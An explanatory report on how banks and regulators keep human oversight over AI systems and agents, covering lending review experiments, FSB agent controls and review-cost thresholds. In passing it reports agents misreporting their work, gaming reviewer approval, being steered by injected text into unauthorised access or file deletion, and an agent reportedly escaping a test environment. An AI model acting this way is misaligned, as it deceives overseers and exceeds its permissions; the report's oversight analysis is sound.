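The law protects the officer's decision, but AI can influence which cases reach the officer. Suppose a bank's monitoring system produces 10,000 alerts a month. AI closes 9,000 of them, and analysts investigate the other 1,000 and pass 100 to the officer. If 1% of the alerts that AI closed should have been reported, the bank would miss 90 cases a month, almost as many as the officer considers, and the officer might never learn about them.

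If analysts reopened 300 of the closed alerts at random each month, they would find about three that deserved a report. Three is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that the AI is closing alerts it shouldn't. At half an hour each, the checks would take 150 hours a month, roughly the work of one full-time employee.

The officer can't solve the problem by reporting everyone the model flags. The National Crime Agency would have to search through many more reports about innocent people, and some of those people might lose access to their accounts in the meantime. Reporting everyone would also leave the decision to the model.

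### Being able to stop an agent

Rules that require someone to be able to intervene suit AI agents better, because an agent may take dozens of small steps for each decision a person would recognise as important. Vietnam's central bank has written such a rule in Circular 53/2026, which took effect on 15 November 2026. VietnamPlus' *AI adoption in banking requires strict supervision* (2026) describes the circular's main provisions.

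The circular classifies an AI system as high-risk if it automatically makes credit decisions of 50 million dong (roughly $1,900) or more, or executes payments above specified thresholds. Providers may still let the system decide, but they must monitor it continuously. Authorised staff must be able to adjust or suspend its decisions and shut it down in an emergency, and the provider must document every intervention.

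The circular also limits the damage an agent can do before anyone reacts. Payments that AI makes for an individual can't exceed 100 million dong a day, about $3,800, or the provider's own internal limit. The ceiling for an organisation is 500 million dong, about $19,000. If an agent paid a criminal's false invoices from a small company's account at midnight, the company could lose that much before staff arrived in the morning, but without a ceiling it could lose everything in the account. Customers must also be able to suspend or revoke the agent's permission to pay, which gives them some protection if the provider is slow to act.

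American supervisors have mostly been asking questions. In October 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, were questioning banks about agents (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, how banks monitor and approve their actions, and whether banks can trace their decisions afterwards. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut an agent down.

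The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the agencies had sent questions to banks of all sizes but weren't yet telling them what to do. The agencies declined to comment.

Many of the questions concerned cybersecurity, where it is difficult both to require approval for an agent's actions and to shut the agent down. An agent that detects an intruder may have to disconnect a server within seconds. If it waits for approval, the intruder can reach other systems, but if it acts on a false alarm, it may cut off customers' payments. Shutting down the agent could leave the bank undefended. The bank has to decide beforehand which servers the agent may disconnect by itself and who will take over the defence if staff switch the agent off.

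Euro area supervisors have asked banks to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, according to one of Reuters' sources, who said some firms still had significant gaps.

The OCC went further on 4 November by publishing a framework for bank examiners. It covers generative AI and agents, which the agencies' April 2026 guidance on models had excluded. According to The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should consider requiring human approval for consequential decisions, keeping records to reconstruct an agent's important actions, and having procedures to suspend the agent or reverse harm.

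Examiners are to focus more on what a system could do than on how advanced it is. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) gives the example that an agent that can start customer transactions may be riskier than a more sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. They would be unlikely to be satisfied with an employee who can shut an agent down but can't see what it is doing.

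The framework creates no new requirements. It mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) points out. But it does show banks what an examiner is likely to ask about, and a bank with no answer might face criticism under the OCC's existing risk management rules.

### The manager who answers for the outcome

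Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA or the PRA can penalise the manager personally, but the regulator has to show that the manager failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Money laundering reporting officers are also senior managers, so they answer for how the bank handles the decisions they make.

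A senior manager can be at fault for a system's failure without having worked on the system. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. The PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately supervised the supplier carrying out the work. A manager whose bank buys an AI agent from a technology company could be in a similar position.

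Suppose an AI lending agent wrongly refuses every applicant from one town for two weeks. The manager responsible for lending may have a good defence if the bank tested the agent, compared refusals by area every day and had staff who could halt it. A manager who never asked for reports on refusals by area would have a much weaker defence. It is harder to judge a manager who took all these precautions and still missed the problem because the agent behaved in a way no test had suggested.

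In January 2026, the FCA launched a review of what advanced AI could mean for consumers and retail finance, including how its rules will cope with cases like this. In *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills, who led the work, doubts that full autonomy would fit the current rules or be acceptable to the British public. He also warns that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the danger shifts from harm within a single firm to harm across the financial system.

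The review nevertheless recommends keeping the present approach to accountability. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), it found the overall regulatory framework sound and proposed no separate rulebook for AI. The law firm asks, however, what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop. The Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are, but A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. Managers need that clarification because the "reasonable steps" standard is vague when the technology is so new that few firms have settled ways of controlling it.

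According to HSF Kramer, one of the review's seven recommendations is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules to it. Another concerns the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities the FCA regulates and those it doesn't. If a customer's AI assistant, supplied by a technology company, moves her savings into an unsuitable account, that company may be outside the perimeter and have no senior manager who answers to the FCA. Mills also wants the FCA to have its own AI tools to detect risks that spread across many firms, since no single manager could be expected to see them.

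Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published guidelines on 7 October 2026 under which financial institutions remain accountable for the AI in their services, even if another company built or runs it. They must keep an inventory of their AI systems that includes the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). AI for credit decisions needs stricter controls, while basic policies are enough for tasks such as proofreading emails.

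Under guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), a bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI service if it can't reduce the risk to a level it accepts, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the first expectations and October 2028 to meet the rest. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on AI agents.

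Many firms would rather decide case by case who is responsible. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 18% of industry respondents put the main responsibility for harm on the regulated institution, compared with 38% of regulators. Firms have a reasonable argument when a supplier changes a model without warning and the bank's tests couldn't have revealed the fault. But a customer who has lost money can't reasonably be expected to work out which company's software caused the loss, and she may have no contract with the supplier. The bank can compensate her first and then try to recover the money from the supplier. In the UK, the bank's contract with the supplier could shift the cost, but the regulator could still penalise the senior manager if it showed that the manager had failed to take reasonable steps.

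## Whether a human reviewer corrects a biased lending model

Regulators can hold a manager responsible for a bank's credit model, and refused borrowers in the EU can ask for a person to review their case. Both protections work only if somebody notices when the model is wrong. If the model scores women or foreigners too low, a reviewer helps them only by overriding its recommendation in the cases it got wrong.

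In a European experiment, bank staff very often overrode an AI without removing its bias. In other studies, some loan officers improved on a model's recommendations, mostly when they had information about the borrower that the model lacked.

### A fair AI, a biased AI and 705 bankers

In 2023, the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of the participants, 705 worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, while the rest worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

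The researchers first needed borrowers whose behaviour they knew, so they lent 528 members of the public 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30) each. The sum tripled, and each borrower could return as much of it as they liked. On average, they returned 108 units.

The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would repay well. The "fair" one used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The "generic" one also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. It was more accurate (92% against 85%), but the researchers had too little data to test the models on a separate group.

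Of the bankers, 225 decided alone, 239 had advice from the fair AI and 241 from the generic one. Each banker chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The AI graded each applicant overall and on every characteristic. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The researchers measured discrimination by estimating how much gender and nationality changed an applicant's chance of selection, after allowing for age, education, income and interview score. Someone who doesn't discriminate by gender would pick a woman over an otherwise identical man about half the time.

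| Average repayment per 100 units lent | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Borrowers the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The bankers did no better than chance, whether they decided alone or with an AI. The AI did not help because they so often ignored its advice. Even when its recommendation was strong, participants across both professions followed it only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

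Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so their overrides didn't single out the biased advice. Bankers without an AI showed no discrimination by gender or nationality. But when the researchers combined lending and hiring, the generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians and shifted their choices towards men. The fair AI removed a preference for women that participants had shown without it, but left German participants' bias against Italians unchanged. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

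*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, attributes the result to *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Participants ignored nearly half of the AI's strongest advice but still adopted some of its bias.

The thirteen participants interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the model. One who worked in finance in Germany said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." A reviewer who takes that view has little reason to override a model that is biased but profitable.

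The experiment differs from real lending in two important ways. Borrowers who kept the money were being selfish, whereas most people who default on a loan have run short of money. The bankers also saw the same facts as the AI, so they could weigh those facts differently but couldn't phone an applicant to learn more.

### How review turns into rubber-stamping

Each participant made only 12 decisions. A loan officer might make that many every morning for years, which gives automation bias time to develop. Even a diligent officer can end up approving nearly everything the model proposes.

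Suppose a reviewer checks 40 of the AI's loan recommendations a day and 38 of them are right. At first she spends ten minutes on each, so she works for more than three hours for every error she finds. Then the bank raises her target to 80 a day, which leaves her five minutes per case. To save time, she starts reading the AI's recommendation first and looking for a reason to disagree, which is quicker than forming her own view. Because the AI is usually right, she seldom finds a reason.

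The reviewer also learns which mistakes get her into trouble. If she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the file shows that she ignored the model. If she accepts a wrongful refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and nobody finds out that he would have repaid. Overriding may also require a written explanation, while agreeing takes one click. Eventually she agrees without reading much, as the Citigroup traders dismissed warnings because most had been harmless.

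In a randomised trial described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) looked at debt cases in which the AI's recommendation was wrong. Reviewers who saw the recommendation tended to get fewer of these cases right than reviewers who worked without it, though the differences were small.

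Experts doing their own job seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine tested online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on subjects they knew little about. The other four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. This may help explain why the European professionals didn't simply follow the AI, but expertise doesn't remove a loan officer's incentive to agree with it.

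### When loan officers knew more than the model

The best evidence that people can add value comes from lenders whose staff know their borrowers. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that offer trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. A neural network run by the credit information company Credit2B recommended a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, the researchers gave staff at a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to raise or lower the limit. Staff at the other lenders could depart from the model only as far as their company's rules allowed.

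Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and their portfolios performed better over the next three months. But they did better than the other lenders on credit risk only among very obscure private firms, which had neither public accounts nor social media pages. One lender's notes recorded a customer's assurance that it would pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms", and this kind of information is hard to turn into a variable for a model.

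Lenders also used the slider to win business. Where they competed for a customer, they took on worse credit risks but gained more orders. That may have been a sensible tradeoff for a supplier of goods, though it would register as a mistake in a model trained only to predict late payment. The experiment was short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

Newer evidence on ordinary loans comes from a Chinese small-business lender that let AI make every decision from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. An officer sees the AI's recommendation, which draws on more than 20,000 variables, then interviews the borrower for about half an hour before deciding. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned, and finds that the officers added profit on average.

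Reviewers added more when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why a lawsuit had arisen. They added less when the borrower came from their own hometown or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at the busiest hours and around national holidays, probably because they were tired.

In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Officers then made better use of what they learned in interviews, and hometown ties and targets did less harm, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more. The comparison covers only loans that officers approved, so it leaves out any good borrowers they turned away.

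None of this shows that officers reduce bias. The closest evidence is Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Staff made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation of the machine's recommendation. The European bankers also had explanations, in the form of grades, but only six facts about each applicant.

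Explanations can also help staff choose which cases to override. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu describes another field experiment, in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Seeing these factors made their disagreements more accurate, but not much more frequent. They did best when they overrode recommendations that seemed contradictory, such as a high-risk rating for an applicant whose main listed factors are her steady income and clean record. Together, staff and algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though staff who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

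Other research is less favourable to loan officers. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The underwriters did as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. They were competing with the algorithm, not reviewing its decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most human overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

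A human reviewer has more to offer when an application is missing an important fact that the applicant can supply. Complexity alone might therefore be a poor reason to send an application to a person. The model may be better suited to an application with 40 accounts and six existing loans if the data already include all the relevant facts.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Banks can easily count how often reviewers override a model, but that count doesn't measure how good the reviewers are. Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 applications, and the model is wrong on 30 of each reviewer's applications.

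| Reviewer | Overrides | Model's errors corrected | New errors made | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each file carefully | 30 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Overrides at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 58 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The first two reviewers both have a 3% override rate, but one removes more than half of the errors and the other nearly doubles them. The bank would have been better off replacing the second of these with the reviewer who approved everything. If the model improved until it made only two errors per 1,000, even an excellent reviewer would override almost nothing, and her record would look like that of someone who approves everything. A high override rate isn't reassuring either, as the European bankers showed.

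### How a bank can test its reviewers

To tell these reviewers apart, a bank needs cases in which it knows the right answer or can find it out later.

*Planted errors* give the quickest result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends adding known mistakes to an AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A bank could add 100 faulty recommendations to the 5,000 that a team reviews each month. If the team catches 60, its true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the bank plants only ten errors and the team catches six, the rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

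The bank can also test for prejudice by giving different reviewers the same invented application, sometimes under a woman's name and sometimes under a man's. When it plants wrong decisions to see whether reviewers catch them, it should include wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. If it plants only approvals, staff will learn to be suspicious of applicants rather than of the model. The bank must make sure that no planted decision reaches a real customer.

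A bank can judge real overrides by whether the borrowers later repay. Suppose a reviewer grants 200 loans that the model would have refused, and the model predicted that 40 of the borrowers would default. If only 22 do, she probably noticed something the model did not capture, but if 41 do, she has only accepted more risk. But when she refuses someone the model would have approved, there is no loan and so no outcome to check. The bank could lend to a small random sample of these applicants anyway, though it would have to accept some losses and wait months or years for the results.

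In a *blind second decision*, another officer judges the same application without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If, for example, the first officers confirm 99% of the model's refusals but the second officers would refuse only 85% of the same applicants, the recommendation is probably swaying the first officers. The bank still doesn't know which group is right, and two officers who share a prejudice will agree with each other, so the bank also needs to look at outcomes.

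Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. A bank could then see how often reviewers change their minds, and in which direction. Another warning sign is review time that keeps falling while the approval rate stays the same. But the researchers caution that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a reviewer who knows that the bank is timing her can leave the file open while she does something else.

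### Reviewing a long chain of actions

A loan officer who reviews a credit score has one number to question, but an AI agent might take 40 steps to prepare the same loan. If she spent 15 seconds reviewing each step, one application would take ten minutes and 50 would take more than eight hours, leaving her no time to speak to borrowers.

Agents also interrupt people to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who repeatedly approve these requests stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Each request may look harmless by itself, but to judge it properly, the reviewer has to keep in mind what the agent has already done, what it plans to do next and how the step could go wrong.

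The reviewer may also be reading an inaccurate account, because agents can misreport their actions or conceal failures. Even some experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A lending agent might write "income verified" after opening a payslip from two years ago. A reviewer who reads only the summary would approve the loan, so the bank needs software that compares the summary with the log of what the agent opened. Software can also check dates and sums before the file reaches her, which leaves her more time for questions that need judgement.

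Her approvals can even make the agent harder to oversee. If its developers treat each approval as a success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but haven't measured it. They argue from earlier research, much of it about software development and other kinds of automation, and didn't test bank staff.

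### Staff who no longer decide cases

Even a reviewer with plenty of time needs to know what a good lending decision looks like, and people learn this largely by making decisions. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same applies to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". New staff may be worse off than experienced ones because they may never acquire the skill.

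When the Chinese lender brought people back in 2023, it hired experienced loan officers from other financial institutions instead of using those who had made its decisions before 2021. If other lenders all automated at once and stopped training loan officers, a bank whose model failed would have no experienced officers to hire.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task without AI. An officer who handles 40 applications a day could decide two of them from the original documents before seeing the AI's recommendation. If each took 20 minutes instead of ten, this would add 20 minutes to her day. The bank could also use her answers as blind second decisions, comparing them with the AI's and with those of colleagues who had seen its advice.

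## How firms decide where a person must step in

A loan officer who is questioning an agent's 40 steps and keeping up her own lending skills can't also check every routine payment, so a bank with many AI systems has to choose which actions its reviewers should check. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) advised firms on this choice in a June 2026 draft and in the final version that October. Its twelve practices are voluntary, and the Board describes them as a menu.

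A bank might use an AI agent to pay suppliers for its small-business customers. It reads each invoice, finds the matching order, works out when the payment is due and sends the money. The bank could let the agent do all this alone, have an employee approve every payment, or require approval only for some.

### Five criteria, and the option of not using AI

In the draft, the Financial Stability Board advised firms to base human oversight on the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. Roughly, materiality is how much the work matters to the bank and its customers, and risk is how likely it is to go wrong and how badly. Paying invoices ranks high on both because the money may be hard to get back, while drafting minutes of internal meetings usually ranks low.

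Autonomy is how much the system does before a person gets involved. The bank can largely control this, for example by letting an agent prepare payments but not send them. It has less control over complexity and explainability, especially if it bought the system from another company. An agent that uses six databases and a language model has more ways to fail than a formula with twelve inputs, and if it pays the wrong supplier, staff will find it harder to work out why.

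These criteria can conflict. Bank of America's fraud filter was simple and easy to explain, but it did serious harm. A bank that averaged a system's scores on the five criteria could give a filter like that too little oversight. It would be safer to closely watch any system whose mistakes could do serious harm, however simple it is.

Sometimes a firm should wait before using AI. The Board describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the conventional model already in use. The new model didn't consistently do better in tests, its training data didn't represent the data it would face in practice, and it was harder to assess. The bank postponed it and kept the old one. Extra reviewers might have caught some of the new model's mistakes, but the bank would have been paying them to supervise a model that hadn't proved better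 than the old one.

The Board generally prefers firms to set standards for acceptable performance before they see test results. Otherwise, managers who are eager to launch an agent may persuade themselves that whatever score it achieved is good enough.

Some large firms bar AI from acting alone in an entire activity. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Staff can easily understand and apply such a rule, but it doesn't specify how carefully they should check the analysis that AI prepares for the trader, and that analysis can still lead to a bad trade.

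### Controls for agents

The Financial Stability Board's draft lists controls that a bank can place on an agent, such as defining which actions it must never take and which need a person's approval. For example, the invoice agent might be barred from changing a supplier's bank details and might need approval to pay a supplier for the first time. The Board also recommends requiring approval for any step outside the agent's original task.

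A bank can also require one or two people to approve transactions above a set value, especially those that use customers' money. Splitting a large payment into smaller ones would avoid this check. If the limit is $1,000, an agent could pay a false $6,000 invoice in seven parts of about $857 each without approval. This could happen even if the agent didn't intend to avoid the limit, because the criminal could send seven invoices. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the total the agent can pay each supplier, and perhaps a daily limit like Vietnam's.

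The bank can also deny the agent direct access to the payment system, so that the agent prepares each payment and an employee sends it. This is stricter than telling the agent to ask first, because the agent may misunderstand that instruction or read a document containing text designed to make it ignore the instruction. Without access, it can't send the money in either case. However, an employee must then handle every payment, and someone who sends 400 a day may start sending them without reading them.

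The Board applies the same thinking to everything else an agent can reach. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the agent gets only the permissions it needs for its task. The invoice agent would be able to read orders and invoices but not personal loan files. The Board also suggests limiting agents' contact with other systems and agents until the firm is confident they can interact safely.

A test at a large life insurer shows why these limits matter. Testers manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). An employee who checked only the agents' finished work might not have noticed these attempts.

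To make such attempts visible, the Board recommends giving each agent its own identifier and recording its important steps. The record may include the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and what it counted as success. That last item could be very useful. Suppose a customer tells the agent to clear her overdue invoices, and it marks a disputed invoice as settled without asking her. The final list would show no overdue invoices, as she asked, but the record would show how the agent cleared them.

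However, a record helps prevent problems only if someone uses it. At the invoice agent's bank, software could compare the record with the agent's permitted tasks and alert staff if the agent started opening more customer files than usual. The Board recommends that someone other than a system's designers monitor it after launch, since designers may be slow to see faults in their own work.

### What changed between June and October

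The final text still ties human oversight to the same five criteria, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). But CNA reported that the Board now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The Board cited feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and their distinct risks. CNA also mentions a July incident that had worried policymakers, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

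A trigger is more precise than a general promise that people will supervise the agent. For example, a firm can require the agent to ask a person before it pays an account that the supplier registered in the past 30 days, and software can check that condition every time. A rule that "staff oversee high-risk payments" leaves the agent, or a busy employee, to decide what counts as high risk.

The Board also dropped its advice to adapt personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent's actions and abilities can also change over time, especially when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

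The comparison with employees had some value. A bank gives a new employee a staff number, limited access and a manager, and an agent needs something similar. But managers also rely on a new employee's common sense, which an agent may lack. An accounts clerk who receives an invoice for 4,000 office chairs from a firm with ten staff will probably ask somebody about it, even if no rule requires her to. Her mistakes also affect only the invoices she handles, while a bank can run a thousand copies of an agent that all make the same mistake. A bank that treated an agent like an employee might also promote it after six good months, even though a change of model in the seventh had made its record a poor guide to how it would perform.

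Banks' trade associations, including the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks, commented on the draft, according to the FSB's list of responses (2026). Banks have some reason to be wary of detailed advice, even when it is voluntary. If examiners treated optional practices as requirements, a small bank could spend months documenting a tool that summarises emails. The FSB says it doesn't intend to impose a prescriptive approach, and that smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need only some of the practices.

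In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, broadly agreed with the Board's account of the benefits and risks. But it called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", a qualification that matters if many banks use the same AI.

Singapore's guidelines, published a week before the Board's final text, also match controls to risk, but they come from a supervisor that can question a bank directly. Singapore has not yet consulted on further guidance for AI agents, so a bank deploying an agent there now can find useful detail in the Board's list of controls.

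### When a review is worth its cost

The Board leaves each firm to choose its own triggers. A simple calculation, offered here only as an illustration, can help a bank decide where to set them. A review is worth its cost when

p × q × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the AI's action is wrong, *q* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from a wrong action, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay.

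Suppose 1% of the invoice agent's payments are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those. Each review takes ten minutes, which costs $5 at $30 an hour, and the delay costs the customer another $1. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, reviewing a $2,000 payment prevents an average loss of $12 and costs $6, so it is worthwhile. Reviewing a $500 payment prevents an average loss of only $3, so it isn't worthwhile. Reviewing breaks even at a payment of $1,000.

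The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Situation | Review payments above |
|---|---|
| AI wrong 1% of the time, reviewer catches 60%, review costs $6 | $1,000 |
| Reviewer catches only 10% | $6,000 |
| AI wrong only 0.1% of the time | $10,000 |
| A longer delay raises the cost to $30 | $5,000 |
| Supplier has just changed its bank details, so 5% are wrong | $200 |

The last row shows why the amount alone is a poor trigger for review. A $500 payment normally doesn't need a review, but it does if the supplier's account number changed yesterday. If one payment in ten had a warning sign like this, and these accounted for half of all errors, the bank could review them above $200 and raise the threshold for the rest to $1,800. This is one way to apply the Board's risk-based triggers.

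The reviewer's detection rate matters as much as the AI's error rate, but banks may know much less about it. They can measure it by planting known errors. A bank that assumes its reviewers catch 60% of errors when they catch only 10% will set the threshold at $1,000 and lose money on every review of a payment below $6,000.

The detection rate also depends on the threshold, because a lower threshold gives reviewers more to do. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a day, of which 400 are above $1,000 and average $5,000. Reviewing those 400 takes about 67 hours of staff time and prevents losses of $12,000. A cautious manager then lowers the threshold to $200 without hiring anyone, which adds 2,600 payments averaging $500. The reviewers now have 3,000 payments to check in the same 67 hours, or 80 seconds each instead of ten minutes. If they then catch only 10% of the errors, they prevent losses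 of $3,300, about a quarter as much as before.

As an agent makes fewer errors, the bank should review fewer payments, but reviewers who rarely see an error may become worse at spotting one. If the agent made errors in 0.1% of payments and reviewers caught 10% of those errors, a review would be worthwhile only for payments above $60,000. The bank might then do better to spend the review money on software that checks account numbers.

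*L* should include only what the bank can't put right afterwards, so it isn't always the size of the payment. If the agent moves $5,000 to the wrong account belonging to the same customer, the bank can move it back the next day. The loss may be $20 worth of inconvenience, in which case a review would prevent an average loss of 12 cents. If the agent sends the $5,000 to a stranger abroad, a review prevents an average loss of $30.

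Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly stop 1% of correct payments and each mistake costs the supplier and customer $100, a review does about $1 of harm on average. That raises the starting threshold from $1,000 to about $1,165. The effect would be larger in fraud screening or lending, where a wrongful refusal can do much more harm than a late payment.

### Where the calculation fails

A bank can't use this rule to avoid a legal duty, such as reviewing a refused loan when an EU borrower asks, or having an officer decide whether to report suspected money laundering. The bank can consider cost when organising this work, but a person must still be involved.

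The rule also works badly for harm that money can't repair. Suppose an agent sends a letter about a woman's new account to the home she shares with an abusive partner. The bank may lose nothing, so the calculation would result in no review. The bank could enter an imaginary loss of $100,000, but then the result would depend entirely on that invented figure. It makes more sense to list the actions that always need a trained employee, such as changing contact details on an account with a safety warning.

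Even when the harm is financial, the bank may count only its own share. If it bears half the loss from a wrong payment and ignores the customer's half, its review threshold doubles from $1,000 to $2,000. Customers would then lose money on payments that were worth reviewing. A bank that wants to treat customers fairly has to include the whole loss in *L*, and regulators may need to check that it does.

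*Correlated errors* occur when one fault causes many decisions to go wrong together. The calculation covers one action at a time, so it leaves them out. For example, an agent might handle 10,000 small refunds a day, of which 1% are wrong on average, at $100 each. Reviewing a refund would prevent an average loss of 60 cents and cost $6, so under the rule the firm would review none of them.

But the agent could have the same 1% error rate by making about 100 unrelated mistakes every day, or by working perfectly for 99 days and then getting every refund wrong on the hundredth, after a faulty update. The bank would lose $1 million that day. If staff reviewed 20 refunds each morning, at a cost of $120 a day, they would almost certainly notice that something was wrong before the agent had processed most of the others. The reviews that the rule had rejected would therefore save the bank several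 thousand dollars a day on average. This works only if the reviewers can see the fault. If the update had also corrupted the customer records they were using, they might approve all 20.

Faults can also spread between banks. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, and three companies accounted for 54% of the relationships with providers of AI models, according to Lewis Silkin. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, 凤凰网 reported. Banks in that position can't estimate *p* very well, and they can't prevent a supplier's faulty update from reaching their competitors at the same time. They can prepare to carry on without the supplier, but only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving one.

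Finally, some actions, such as instant payments and most automated trades, happen too fast for a person to review beforehand. In the draft, the Board warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as quoted in CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. For these actions, the bank must set limits in advance and check samples afterwards.

### Checking results or checking the whole process

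Most British firms that use agents still have staff decide whether to act on the agents' recommendations, and another 14% of surveyed firms planned to deploy agents within a year, according to Lewis Silkin. Few of the firms using agents have given them broad autonomy. Where staff make the decision, safety depends heavily on how well they examine the recommendations. If they accept an agent's advice without reading it, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm would report in a survey.

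The Financial Stability Board doubts that checking an agent's final output is enough. In its draft, it advised firms to consider whether the agent's actions were appropriate, as well as whether it achieved its goal. For example, the invoice agent might pay the right supplier the right amount after reading the private files of 300 other customers, and a reviewer who saw only the payment would approve it.

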